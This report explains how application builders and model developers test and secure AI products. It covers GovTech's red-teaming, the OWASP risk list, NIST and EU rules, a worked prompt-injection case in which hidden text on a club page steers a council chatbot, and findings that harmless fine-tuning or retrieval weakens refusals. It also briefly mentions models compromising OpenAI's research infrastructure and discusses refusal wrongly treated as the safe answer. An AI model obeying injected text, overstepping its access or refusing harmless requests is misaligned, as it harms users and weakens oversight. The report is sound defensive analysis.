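The team had most success grading answers for safety with a general-purpose language model instructed to recognise refusals, and it advises builders to check any automated grader against human judgement. The choice of grader can matter a great deal. In *RAG-Safety-Bench*, Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026) had three public safety classifiers grade the same answers. On questions about fraud, WildGuard flagged 16.2% of answers as unsafe and LlamaGuard 14.8%, but ShieldGemma only 0.2%. ShieldGemma's four policies cover dangerous content, harassment, hate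 and sexual material but not fraud, so a benefits agency that relied on it could get a nearly perfect score for fraud without having tested for it.

Goh and colleagues sometimes treat refusal as the safe answer, even where a sympathetic reply would do no harm. Their example is a refund chatbot whose owner, worried about liability, wants it to avoid discussing self-harm. Refusal is a poor rule for emergencies. One of GovTech's example prompts comes from a user who appears to be standing on a high ledge, and a bare refusal would protect the agency more than the user. A better test would require the chatbot to give a crisis line number.

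No score guarantees safety, and the team sets no pass mark. It suggests using the first result as a baseline, reading the failures, and deciding whether the organisation can accept them. Even if a chatbot passes all n independent tests, its true failure rate could be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. For 1,600 prompts that is 0.19%, or 19 failures in every 10,000 similar attacks. The 33,600 harder prompts would not reduce this limit 21-fold, because they are not independent: they repeat the same 1,600 requests in different forms.

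According to Goh and colleagues, the tests revealed risks early enough for the developers of both chatbots to address them before launch. The two chatbots also responded quite differently because their developers had configured them differently. The team reports no scores from before or after the changes, so outsiders cannot judge how much safer the chatbots became. GovTech later developed two shared services for its product teams, Litmus, which runs the tests, and Sentinel, which provides filters and other guardrails.

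The team also worries that testing by application builders could shift the burden away from model developers, and says its method should complement developers' tests. The worry is reasonable, since GovTech's prompts could not show whether a model helps an expert design a virus.

### Model engineering and application engineering

The table compares the two kinds of work.

| | Model developer | Application builder |
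|---|---|---|
| Users | Almost anyone, for purposes the developer cannot foresee | A narrower group, such as residents asking about one public service |
| What counts as harm | Mainly harms that are serious in any setting, such as help with weapons | Those harms, plus failures particular to the service, such as political comment from a government chatbot |
| What it can change | Training data, weights, classifiers, access to the model | Instructions, documents, tools, permissions, filters, the choice of model |
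| How it writes tests | Experts look for the limits of the model's abilities and safeguards, sometimes with safeguards off | Staff write realistic prompts and send them through the finished product |
| How it fixes faults | Retrains the model or a classifier, which affects every customer | Edits an instruction, removes a document or restricts a tool, which affects one product |
| When the model is updated | Decides the date and repeats its own tests | Repeats its tests on the new version, adjusts the product or changes supplier |

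The builder's fixes are usually faster and cheaper, but some only hide the problem. Removing a tool is more dependable than adding an instruction. An instruction never to give medical advice, for example, may work on every test prompt but fail when a user phrases the request differently.

Updates are harder for the builder, because the model can change while the builder's own software stays the same. Resistance to jailbreaks declined between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, so a company that tested its chatbot on the older model and then switched could have lost protection without changing its code. Updates can also make a model more restrictive. After Anthropic added a classifier to Fable 5 in July, the model interrupted more harmless coding requests.

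Goh and colleagues recommend testing periodically after launch and automatically whenever a team changes its software. Litmus supports these automatic tests. A team that builds on a hosted model also needs to test whenever the supplier changes the model. If the supplier offers dated versions, the team can stay on the old one while it runs the saved prompts on the new one and compares the scores for each risk. It should also run a set of ordinary questions to catch unnecessary refusals.

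### The main risks in the OWASP list

The risks missing from GovTech's list are prominent in OWASP's better-known list of the ten main risks to applications built on language models. OWASP is a non-profit foundation that publishes guidance on software security. OWASP (2026) released the current edition of the list in early August. The table follows the order in SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*.

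| Rank | Risk | Rank in 2025 | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prompt injection | 1 | Text in the input makes the model behave in ways the builder did not intend |
| 2 | Sensitive information disclosure | 2 | The application reveals private or confidential data |
| 3 | Excessive agency | 6 | The model takes a damaging action that the builder should not have made possible |
| 4 | Supply chain | 3 | A model, dataset or program from another source is faulty or fake |
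| 5 | Data and model poisoning | 4 | An attacker tampers with the model or the data used to train it |
| 6 | Unbounded consumption | 10 | An attacker runs up computing costs or overloads the service |
| 7 | Misinformation | 9 | A person or program acts on a convincing but wrong answer |
| 8 | Hidden context exposure | 7, under another name | A user extracts the builder's instructions or a password left in them |
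| 9 | Vector and embedding weaknesses | 8 | Flaws in the document search give the model the wrong material |
| 10 | Improper output handling | 5 | Other software runs or displays the model's output without checking it |

For this edition, OWASP compared practitioners' votes with 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases, and could classify 6,639 of those incidents. Invicti, which sells security software, reports in *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) that the votes counted for three-quarters of the ranking and the incidents for one-quarter. The largest difference was for misinformation, which ranked near the bottom in the votes and near the top in the incident data. For a government chatbot, misinformation could mean wrongly telling a family that it does not qualify for a grant.

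Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that prompt injection would not have made the top ten on incidents alone. OWASP says security teams work hard to prevent it, so fewer successful attacks reach public databases. That is plausible but hard to check, because the count would also be low if practitioners overestimated the risk or if victims rarely noticed attacks. A builder can determine how serious the risk is for its own product by looking at what the model reads and what it can do.

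### An instruction hidden in a document

Suppose a town council runs a chatbot that answers questions about community halls. It searches pages uploaded by local clubs, and it can view and change residents' bookings. A choir uploads a page about its next concert and, as a prank, adds an instruction, in white text on a white background, for any AI assistant to end its answer with a joke about penguins.

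A resident then asks which hall has a piano. The search tool finds the choir's page, and the council's software combines the council's instructions, the page and the resident's question into one text for the model. Nothing in that text physically separates commands from data, so the model may answer the question and add a penguin joke, even if its developer trained it to resist commands that appear in data.

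The joke is harmless, but it shows that a stranger can give the chatbot orders. Someone else could hide an instruction to cancel the resident's booking. Every question that brings up that page would trigger the instruction until somebody removed the text.

OWASP attributes excessive agency to too many functions, too many permissions and too much autonomy, and the council can reduce all three.

| Restriction | What the chatbot cannot do, even if it obeys the hidden text |
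|---|---|
| It has no tool for sending email or posting to other websites | Send the resident's details to a stranger with such a tool |
| The booking system gives it only the logged-in resident's records | Reveal or change anyone else's booking |
| It can read bookings but not change them | Cancel or move a booking |
| If it must be able to make changes, the resident confirms each one on a separate screen | Make a change without the resident's approval |
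| The web page does not automatically load images or links from its answers | Leak information by hiding it in a web address |

The council's ordinary software has to enforce these limits, because the hidden text may also override an instruction telling the model not to cancel bookings. The limits don't prevent the joke or a false statement that a hall closes on Sundays. To address those, the council could check uploads for hidden text and show residents the page each answer came from.

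Steve Wilson, who founded the OWASP list, said in OWASP's September 2026 announcement that security has to evolve by "assuming AI will sometimes fail or be fooled" and limiting what the system can reach. Under this approach, the application builder does most of the work. A model that resists more injections still helps, especially where a product needs broad permissions to be useful.

### How harmless fine-tuning weakens refusals

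Builders can also weaken a model's safeguards by accident. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) tested Meta's open Llama models and OpenAI's closed GPT-3.5 Turbo, and found that fine-tuning even on ordinary, harmless data could make a model less safe, though malicious data did more damage. Stanford HAI, whose researchers took part in the study, concluded that letting customers fine-tune a closed model brings its risks closer to those of an open one.

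Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, fine-tuned models that had refused almost every harmful request in a standard test. After fine-tuning on only 100 harmless examples, the worst-affected model complied with 85.7% of the harmful requests. A similar amount of fine-tuning lowered accuracy on a set of science questions by only about 10%, so a builder that checked only whether its model still did its job might miss the loss of safety.

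One earlier explanation was that a few unusual examples in the data conflict with the model's safety training. Guo and colleagues tested this with examples that conflicted strongly with safety training, examples that conflicted little, and randomly chosen examples. All three sets did comparable damage, so a builder cannot protect the model just by removing suspicious examples.

The researchers then looked inside the model as it prepared the first word of its answer to a harmful request. At each layer of the network, they compared the scores of words that typically begin a refusal with those of words that begin a compliant answer:

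m = R − C

R is the highest score of any refusal word, C is the highest score of any compliance word, and m is the margin R − C. When m is positive at the end, the model tends to refuse. With invented numbers, a safe model might finish with R = 12 and C = 9, for a margin of 3. After harmless fine-tuning, R might fall only to 11 while C rises to 14, so the margin would be −3 and the model would comply.

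Guo and colleagues saw roughly this. The refusal signal still rose through the network, but the compliance signal rose earlier and higher. When they copied internal activity from one version of the model into the other, the final layer most influenced whether the model refused. Fine-tuning had apparently left the model able to recognise a harmful request but changed what it did next.

The damage is fairly easy to repair. A few safety examples restored refusals, and starting each answer with a fixed refusal-style phrase halved the rate of harmful answers without further training. Two gentler training methods also helped with small datasets, but less so as the datasets grew. A builder that has to fine-tune can add safety examples to its data and rerun its refusal tests afterwards. In the European Union, a company that modifies a model may also take on legal duties.

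Hospitals have a particular reason to check, because many medical models are fine-tuned versions of general ones and can be less safe than the originals. *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a test of medical safety in Japanese conversations, gave the general model Qwen3-32B a safety score of 6.40 and a medical version of it 4.85. For the smaller Qwen3-8B, the score fell from 5.60 to 4.50. In *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026), three families of medical models were also less safe than the general models they were based on, but a fourth, UltraMedical, was consistently safer.

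### How document search changes a model's safety

Many builders use retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, instead of fine-tuning. The software searches a collection of documents for passages related to the user's question and gives the model those passages along with the question. This often makes answers more accurate, and one might expect trustworthy documents to make the model safer too.

*RAG LLMs are Not Safer* (An, Zhang and Dredze, 2025) tested that expectation with 5,592 harmful questions and eleven models. For each question, a search tool fetched five paragraphs from Wikipedia. Eight of the models gave unsafe answers markedly more often with the paragraphs than without them. Llama-3-8B's rate of unsafe answers rose from 0.3% to 9.2%.

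The documents themselves were mostly innocent. In 94.7% of cases, none of the five paragraphs contained a harmful answer. Llama-3-8B gave unsafe answers 7.9% of the time in those cases and 31.5% of the time in the rest, which accounts for the total:

0.947 × 7.9% + 0.053 × 31.5% = 7.5% + 1.7% = 9.2%

More than four-fifths of the unsafe answers therefore came from safe documents. Sometimes the model misused harmless information, for example by turning a passage about police tracking cars by GPS into advice on evading pursuit. At other times it added dangerous details from its training, despite instructions to use only the documents. An and colleagues suspect that safety training does not carry over well to a task that looks like summarising sources. Even one document could change a model's behaviour, and more documents made unsafe answers more likely.

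The study could not fully separate the effect of a document's topic from the effect of having more text to read. Indira Saravanan and Fraser separated the two in September 2026, using 346 harmful questions and five small open models. They gave each model no documents, a set of documents that included the answer, a set on the same topic without the answer, or a random set on safe subjects. The table shows how often each model correctly answered the harmful questions.

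| Model | No documents | Answer included | Same topic, no answer | Random documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 25.7% | 74.9% | 8.7% | 2.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.4% | 41.3% | 4.3% | 0.3% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 26.0% | 90.7% | 18.8% | 0.9% |
| Phi-4-14B | 10.4% | 41.0% | 12.7% | 3.2% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 15.9% | 82.9% | 17.3% | 2.3% |

Every model became far more helpful to a malicious user when the documents contained the answer. Random documents made the models less helpful to such a user, so longer text alone does not explain the earlier result. The models often declined because these documents lacked the information, so the low figures in the last column are not all signs of good safety training. A model that declined for this reason might well comply if the documents included the information.

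The results for documents on the same topic only partly support An and colleagues. When Indira Saravanan and Fraser used classifiers to judge whether answers were harmful, three models were about as safe with the documents as without them, or safer. Phi-4 was slightly less safe, and Qwen-2.5 was clearly less safe. One of Qwen-2.5's answers stated that the documents did not explain how to disperse a chemical agent, but still included instructions for doing so.

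An and colleagues had also concluded that the safest model without retrieval will probably be the safest with it. That held for Phi-4, the safest of the five in both settings, but Qwen went from third-safest without documents to least safe when it had the answer. A builder can use published safety scores to draw up a shortlist, but still has to test those models with its own documents. Builders also should not expect the same percentages in their own products, because these experiments left out the filters and other protections that commercial products normally have, and the newer experiment used no large commercial models.

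### Is safety a property of the model?

The evidence from fine-tuning and retrieval supports the broader argument in *AI safety is not a model property* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) that a model usually lacks the information needed to tell misuse from legitimate use. The paper's main example is phishing, in which a criminal's email tricks someone into opening a malicious attachment or link. The email might say only that a project deadline is near and that the details are attached. The harmful part is in the attachment, which the model doesn't have access to, so it would have to refuse to write any emails to be sure of refusing the phishing ones.

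They make a similar argument about disinformation. Even a model that never wrote anything false could help a propagandist, who can ask it for accurate summaries of real news stories and add the misleading context later.

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the main defences against misuse should be outside the model, at the points where attacks reach their victims. Email scanners and lists of dangerous websites, for example, stop phishing whether a person or a model wrote it. Defenders should use tests of models to learn what attackers will soon be able to do. Outsiders should lead this testing, because a developer gains little from building the best possible attack with its own product.

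They allow a few exceptions, including child sexual abuse images and copyrighted text that a model has memorised. They first included sexual images made without consent, but withdrew that example after a reader pointed out that a model cannot determine who has consented. They still think it reasonable for a developer to block all nude images, because that restricts legitimate users much less than blocking all emails would.

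The argument is strong for phishing, where the request contains almost no evidence of intent, but weaker for AI agents that carry out a whole attack. The models that broke into the UK AI Security Institute's simulated company network had to find the weaknesses, write the attack and use it, which gave them much more information than one innocent-looking email would. The network alone still could not have shown whether its owner had authorised the attack, which is why developers also vet security professionals.

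*AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply published in May 2024, argues that some safety measures make sense in the model and others in the system or its setting, and that blanket rules in either direction are unhelpful. Several cases support this view.

GovTech's method assumes that the application builder wants the product to be safe. A criminal building a tool for writing ransomware will not test it for refusals or add a filter, but the developer of a hosted model can still cut off that customer's access.

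Application builders also have no control over some of the decisions that affect a model's safety. Those who built products on Stable Diffusion could not have removed the abuse images from its training data before the model was trained, and a hospital that uses a model cannot protect the developer's weights from a foreign intelligence service.

Narayanan and Kapoor might accept some of this. They say that training and testing models is useful, and they think misuse is easier to detect from an account's history than by judging each request alone. The developer of a hosted model often has that history, so much of the safety work can still belong to the developer even if safety depends mostly on things outside the model.

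### Gains added after training

In a June 2026 position paper, *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains*, Goemans, Altman and colleagues from Google DeepMind and GovAI point out that other people can make a model more capable after its developer has finished testing it. They describe three ways this happens today.

The first is to let a model do more computation before it answers. DeepSeek-V3.2 beat the generally stronger Gemini 3 on several benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens. Extra computation reduces the lead of hosted models over open ones, which are harder to safeguard.

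The second is to build better software around the model, as Riegler and colleagues did with their harness. Goemans and colleagues cite a Chinese state-sponsored group that built a complex system around Anthropic's Claude Code in 2025. Such software costs little compared with training a model, and a successful design can spread freely. The researchers acknowledge that most applications do not make a model more dangerous than its developer expected. For example, a chatbot that looks up hall bookings is unlikely to change an assessment of the model's cyber risk.

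The third is to combine a model with something its developer lacks, such as classified data, specialised equipment or government expertise. Research that Goemans and colleagues cite suggests that a specialised dataset can sometimes improve performance as much as a 1,000-fold increase in pre-training computation. It is hard to know how often secret data would help that much, because outsiders cannot test it.

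These gains weaken any rules that rely mainly on tests before release. Goemans and colleagues suggest that developers estimate what an attacker with a given budget could get out of a model in a given time, instead of looking for the model's absolute limit. They also want oversight of the systems people build on models, the organisations that supply them, AI agents and cloud computing. But they expect tests and safeguards on the model to remain important, and accept that some of the additions may face serious legal and technical obstacles.

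For most application builders, GovTech's kind of test is still the right place to start, because their products are more likely to give bad advice or leak a record than to create a new weapon. But a defence ministry that connects a model to classified research would have to test for dangerous new abilities itself, or bring in the developer's specialists under security clearance, because the developer could not otherwise see the data that gave the model those abilities.

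## Secure development standards: the NIST guidance for model producers

GovTech's method is for teams that build products on a model. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US federal agency whose standards many private companies follow voluntarily, has written two guides for the companies that make the models. SP 800-218A, published in July 2024, covers protecting a model and its software from attackers. AI 800-1, a draft whose second version appeared in January 2025, covers protecting the public from people who misuse a model.

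SP 800-218A is meant to prevent break-ins to computer systems, such as the theft of a model's weights from the developer's servers. A paying customer can jailbreak the same model even if the developer's computer security works perfectly. NIST calls the theft unauthorised access and the jailbreak unauthorised use. A company can be good at preventing one but not the other. For instance, the people who used Grok to undress strangers in images did not need to breach any of xAI's systems.

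### The Secure Software Development Framework

SP 800-218A extends the Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF), which NIST wrote for software of every kind. Most methods of organising software work say little about security, so the SSDF offers practices that a team can add to whatever method it already uses. NIST's *Secure Software Development Framework SSDF* sorts them into four groups:

- Prepare the organisation, for example by assigning responsibilities and training staff.
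- Protect the software from tampering and unauthorised access.
- Produce software with as few security flaws as possible, through careful design, review and testing.
- Respond to flaws that turn up after release, and prevent similar ones.

Each practice consists of tasks that describe a result and leave the choice of tools to the team. One task is to store code so that only authorised people and programs can access it, which a bank and a three-person company can do in very different ways. The framework applies from the start of a project because the same level of security generally costs less when a team deals with it earlier (Booth, Ogata and colleagues, 2025, *Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF) Version 1.2*).

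NIST also publishes versions of the framework for particular fields. The version for generative AI, SP 800-218A, is titled *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* (Booth, Souppaya and colleagues, 2024). It keeps the original tasks with a few changes, adds six new ones and gives every task a high, medium or low priority. Booth and colleagues describe it as a starting point to adapt and warn against treating it as a checklist.

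### What the guide adds for AI models

A reviewer can read the code of ordinary software, but a model's behaviour comes mostly from its training data and weights, which nobody can review line by line. Most of NIST's additions therefore extend the care that good teams already take with code to data and weights.

A careful software team checks code from outside suppliers before using it. The SSDF had no equivalent task for training data, although an attacker can plant text on a website to influence any model later trained on it (data poisoning). Booth and colleagues added a high-priority task to analyse data for signs of poisoning, bias, lack of variety and tampering before using it to train, fine-tune or test a model. They also added a task to record where the data came from and which data has no known origin. For a dataset like LAION-5B, this record would give a web address for each image,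 but often not who had put the image there.

These checks are meant to protect the model's security. A team could complete them all without looking for child abuse images, because such images do not make a model easier to hack. AI 800-1 lists removing known abuse images among its safeguards.

Software companies already limit who can change their code, and Booth and colleagues recommend stricter limits on access to model weights. A developer should give staff only indirect access, such as through a service that runs the model, and should consider preventing all human access. It should store the weights separately from the training data and add extra protections, such as encryption, approval by more than one person, or computers with no network connection, in proportion to the risk. It should also store reward models, the graders used in reinforcement learning, separately from the model and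 data. Someone who tampered with a grader like the ones OpenAI used for safe completions could change what a model learned without direct access to its weights.

Even when model weights are public, people who download them need to know that their copy is genuine. Booth and colleagues therefore recommend issuing digital signatures or cryptographic hashes, which are short codes that change if anyone alters the file.

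The SSDF already recommended that teams separate and protect the computers they develop software on. The AI guide adds continuous monitoring of every part of that environment that holds a model or its data, with an alert when activity involving a model passes a risk threshold. This monitoring looks more important now than it did in 2024, because OpenAI's models compromised parts of the company's research infrastructure in July 2026. OpenAI then monitored GPT-6 Astra's tool use in much the way the guide recommends.

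Fixing a flaw in a model may require retraining, which is slow and expensive and can introduce new flaws, whereas a programmer can often fix a flaw in ordinary software by changing a few lines and rerunning the tests. Booth and colleagues recommend testing a model again whenever its developer retrains it or adds a source of data. They also recommend setting criteria in advance for when to stop using a model or return to an earlier version. They suggest being ready to carry on by other means, as companies that had built products on Claude Fable 5 needed to be in June 2026.

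The guide covers only cybersecurity and leaves out the deployment and operation of AI systems. A developer that followed all of it could still release a model that would help any user make a weapon on request.

### Model producers, system producers and acquirers

Booth and colleagues wrote for model producers (the companies this report calls model developers), system producers (which this report calls application builders) and acquirers (organisations that obtain a finished product or service containing AI). The guide does not assign each task to a group, but suggests that an acquirer sign an agreement with its suppliers specifying who performs each task and how they will attest that they have done it.

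If a hospital bought its chatbot from a software company instead of building one, the three organisations might divide the work like this:

| Area | Model producer | System producer (the software company) | Acquirer (the hospital) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Checks the data and records its origin | Does the same for any data it uses in fine-tuning | Asks whether its patients' data will be used for training |
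| Weights | Restricts access and issues signatures | Protects any copy it downloads or fine-tunes | Usually never holds them |
| Testing | Tests each new version for security flaws | Scans and tests the model before building on it, and validates what goes in and out | Checks the evidence that both suppliers provide |
| Faults after release | Accepts reports and corrects the model | Passes on reports and keeps an earlier version or a second model ready | Reports problems and keeps a procedure for working without the chatbot |

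The agreement's value depends on the evidence behind it. A software company that uses a hosted model cannot inspect the training data or see who has access to the weights, so it has to trust the developer's statement. A single hospital is also unlikely to persuade a large developer to change its standard contract. The shared vocabulary still helps, because a buyer that asks about a named task will get a more useful answer than one that asks whether the product is secure.

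### AI 800-1 applied to a planned release

NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) sets out seven objectives for managing misuse, each with practices, recommendations and records to keep. Suppose a company plans to build a model for writing and repairing software, host it for six months, and then publish the weights.

Before training a model, the company identifies the risks. It looks at how people have used and misused similar available models, then writes threat profiles. One might describe a ransomware gang that has to find a way into a hospital's network, write an attack, spread through the network, lock the files and collect a payment. The model could help with the early steps but probably not with collecting the money. A foreign intelligence service would need a separate profile because it could use the same ability differently.

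The company next estimates the likelihood and impact of each harm, compared with what attackers can do already. With invented numbers, suppose gangs of this kind carry out 20 successful attacks a year, the model without safeguards would raise that to 26, and each attack costs its victims $1 million:

added risk = (26 − 20) × $1 million = $6 million a year

**2. Plan.** The company decides which safeguards each expected ability would require and what evidence would show that they were adequate. It budgets time and money for the safeguards and writes down what it will do if tests show they are too weak. Delaying a launch is much harder if the company first considers these questions a week before the launch date.

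**3. Protect the model from theft.** NIST advises against developing a model that depends on secrecy until the risk of theft is low enough, and recommends adjusting or halting development if that risk rises. It refers developers to the SSDF for help in judging that risk. This objective no longer applies to the weights once the company publishes them.

In the fourth step, measurement, the company starts with inexpensive automated tests and moves to more expensive ones if the results are worrying or unclear. An easy test is most informative when the model fails it, because a model that cannot find flaws in short pieces of code will probably not find them in a hospital's software. A model that passes might still fail at the harder task. A later test could compare how well people complete a hacking exercise with and without the model. Testers should get the best performance they can from the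 model and allow for attackers who have more time or money than they do.

The company also hires a red team to act as attackers and try to get past the safeguards. NIST recommends giving the team at least as much information as real attackers would have, and testing the model with and without safeguards and inside a finished product. SecureBio discovered through this comparison that GPT-6.2 Astra had lost its refusals.

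**5. Add safeguards and decide.** Suppose the company estimates from the red team's results that its safeguards would prevent two-thirds of the extra attacks. The remaining risk is $2 million a year, which is below the $3 million the company has decided to accept, so it could release the model. But if real attackers are more persistent than the red team and the safeguards prevent only one-third, the remaining risk is $4 million. NIST therefore suggests a margin of safety, which should be larger for harms that are more severe or less certain. If the company doubled its estimate to allow for error, it would get $4 million and would have to improve its safeguards, limit the release or delay it.

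The company needs to decide separately whether to publish the weights. After publication, attackers could remove most of the safeguards, which would bring the risk back towards $6 million unless equally capable open models had appeared in the meantime. The six months of hosting provide evidence for this decision by showing how people use the model.

**6. Monitor and respond.** During those months, automated systems scan for misuse and staff review what those systems flag. The company can rehearse its response to an emergency, pay outsiders who find weaknesses, and promise not to sue or suspend researchers who act in good faith. After publication, it depends mostly on reports from the public and from sites that host copies of the model. It can ask those sites to act against versions altered for misuse.

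**7. Disclose.** The company publishes its test methods, results and safeguards, in as much detail as it can without helping attackers. It also tells application builders what they should do themselves, and shares verified reports of misuse with other developers and incident databases.

The company itself sets the $3 million limit in the fifth step, even though the attacks would harm other people. NIST tells developers to consider their legal obligations when setting such a limit, but does not suggest a figure or a method for choosing one.

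### Objections and the second draft

NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* lists the main changes made after more than 70 experts commented on the first draft, which NIST published in July 2024. The second draft adds appendices on measuring risk, chemical and biological misuse, and cyber misuse. It also puts more emphasis on marginal risk and gives more advice to developers of open models and to other companies in the supply chain, such as cloud providers and app stores.

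The guidance applies to "dual-use foundation models", which have at least tens of billions of parameters, work in a wide range of contexts, and perform well, or could easily be made to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to the public. In the GovAI comment *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, Schuett, Williams and colleagues estimated that developers had already released at least 180 models that met the size condition. They thought few if any of these posed a serious risk, but a developer could not easily tell whether its own model counted. They proposed listing clear cases, for example by including any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.

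The second draft kept the definition, which still leaves out small specialised models, though Schuett and colleagues had suggested that parts of the guidance might suit biological design tools. The protein models that Maiwald and colleagues studied had at most 3 billion parameters, so they would be too small to meet it. The size condition also excludes many image generators, even though NIST names sexual abuse imagery as one of the harms it wants to prevent.

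**Open models.** Several objectives assume that the developer can monitor how people use a model and withdraw it. *Public Comment on the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute's Draft Document* (Titus and Langevin, 2024), written for the Federation of American Scientists, praised the first draft for acknowledging that sharing weights limits a developer's ability to monitor and respond, but criticised it for not distinguishing a model's total risk from the risk it adds to existing tools. Schuett and colleagues wanted different treatment for open-model developers and less demanding practices for developers of less capable models.

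NIST partly addressed these objections. The second draft applies only to the additional risk a model creates, adjusts monitoring to how a developer releases its model, and qualifies protection against theft with "if necessary". The AI Alliance, a coalition that promotes open AI development, says NIST adopted many of its recommendations.

NIST asks developers to have evidence that a safeguard works before they rely on it, but acknowledges that safeguards are often brittle and that there are few ways to test them under realistic conditions. Schuett and colleagues wanted developers to validate their tests and risk estimates, and doubted that a release decision should depend on estimates of probability and severity. They preferred thresholds based on what a model can do, combined with adequate safeguards, which is closer to how OpenAI's Preparedness Framework works. Their doubt applies to the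 invented coding model, because its release depended entirely on whether the safeguards would prevent two-thirds of attacks or one-third, something a red-team exercise can rarely determine.

Titus and Langevin complained that the first draft of the guidance never defined when a risk was "adequately managed", and that it recommended halting development in one place but only adjusting plans in another. They also found its advice on safer training insufficient and wanted releases in stages. The second draft recommends staged release and says that delaying development may be appropriate if no practical safeguard is sufficient, but it still has no test for "adequately managed". In its *Comment on AISI's Second Draft* (2025), the Center for AI Policy welcomed the advice for the wider supply chain but listed risk thresholds first among five further changes it wanted.

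The Center for Data Innovation's *Comments to AISI on Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024) asked for a way to report incidents and for attention to misuse that spreads through networks of AI agents. The second draft of the guidance tells developers to share reports in a common format but lets each developer define which events to report. Two companies could therefore follow the advice and still publish figures that are not comparable.

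### The status of both guides in late 2026

President Biden's executive order on AI required NIST to write SP 800-218A. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but in April 2026, NIST's updated project page still listed the guide as final. The guide supplements version 1.1 of the Secure Software Development Framework. Booth, Ogata and colleagues published a draft of version 1.2 in December 2025, with new practices for improving security over time and delivering reliable updates. Once NIST finishes the revision, it will have to check that the guide still fits the framework.

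AI 800-1 appears never to have got past its second draft. NIST released that draft five days before Trump revoked the order, and took comments until 15 March 2025. The agency is still processing the comments, according to *National Institute of Standards and Technology updated guidelines on managing misuse risk*, an entry by the tracking service Digital Policy Alert. A company can take good ideas from the draft, but should not describe it as an adopted US standard.

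NIST has continued to work on parts of the same problem, and now often writes "SI", for super intelligence, where it used to write "AI". On 24 November 2026 it published a draft on measuring uplift, open for comment until 22 February, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), published earlier that month, reports on a workshop about AI incidents, including misuse, with more than 400 participants. It lists helping model developers prepare for incidents as an area for future work. NIST (2026) has also drafted a new edition of its catalogue of attacks on AI systems that focuses on AI agents. SP 800-218A relies on an edition from before agents were common.

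### Certification under ISO/IEC 42001

NIST does not certify companies against either guide. A company that wants a certificate can use ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023. It sets requirements for an AI management system, which is the set of policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and regular reviews an organisation uses to control its AI work. The standard applies to organisations that develop, provide or use AI, so a model developer and a hospital could both be certified. For certification, an outside auditor examines the organisation's records, interviews staff and checks whether they follow the procedures.

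The certificate is useful evidence that someone is responsible for AI risks and reviews them regularly, but it does not show that a particular model is safe. The organisation chooses which of its activities the certificate covers and sets its own criteria for acceptable risk. The auditor does not have to try to jailbreak the model or measure how much it would help an attacker. An audit of OpenAI's procedures would probably not have revealed the refusals missing from the early version of GPT-6.2 Astra. A buyer should check that the certificate covers the product it wants and ask for test results on the current version of the model.

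## The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models

Some of what NIST's guides recommend is now law in the European Union. Since August 2025 the AI Act has required companies that offer a general-purpose model in the EU to document it. Developers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm. A code of practice published in July 2025 sets out practical steps for meeting these duties. The code is voluntary, but since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers that break the Act.

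### Duties for models and duties for systems

The Act treats a general-purpose model separately from the AI systems that people build with it, such as a hospital's chatbot. A general-purpose model can perform many different tasks and go into many products. The table shows the main duties when a software company builds the chatbot on another company's model and sells it to the hospital.

| Role under the Act | Who has it here | Main duties |
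|---|---|---|
| Provider of a general-purpose model | The company that trained the model | Document the model for authorities and for companies that build on it, have a copyright policy, publish a summary of the training content |
| Provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk | The same company, if its model is among the most advanced | All of the above, and also evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure |
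| Provider of an AI system | The software company | Make sure the chatbot tells users that it is an AI, and meet further requirements if the system is high-risk |
| Deployer | The hospital | Label any deepfakes it publishes and, if the system is high-risk, use it as instructed and have competent people oversee it |

Systemic risks are large-scale harms specific to the most advanced models, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. High-risk systems, a separate category, are products used where mistakes could seriously affect people's safety or rights, such as software that sorts job applications.

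A company with several roles has the duties of each. OpenAI, for example, trains models and also sells ChatGPT. *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign Code of Practice*, an article by PPC Land, explains that a model developer keeps its duties when someone else builds the model into a product, unless the developer has explicitly ruled out distribution in the EU.

Developers that release a model under a free and open-source licence can avoid the documentation duties, but only if the model has no systemic risk. They still need a copyright policy and a summary of the training content.

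### The computing thresholds

The European Commission decides whether a model is general-purpose mainly by the computation used to train it, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single calculations such as multiplying two numbers. Under its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP.

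Developers can estimate the figure with a common rule of thumb:

training computation ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The models in the *Deep Ignorance* experiment had 6.9 billion parameters and were trained on 550 billion tokens. This took about 2.3 × 10²² FLOP, which is below both thresholds. Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens would take about 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so the model would count as general-purpose but would not be presumed to pose systemic risk under the Act.

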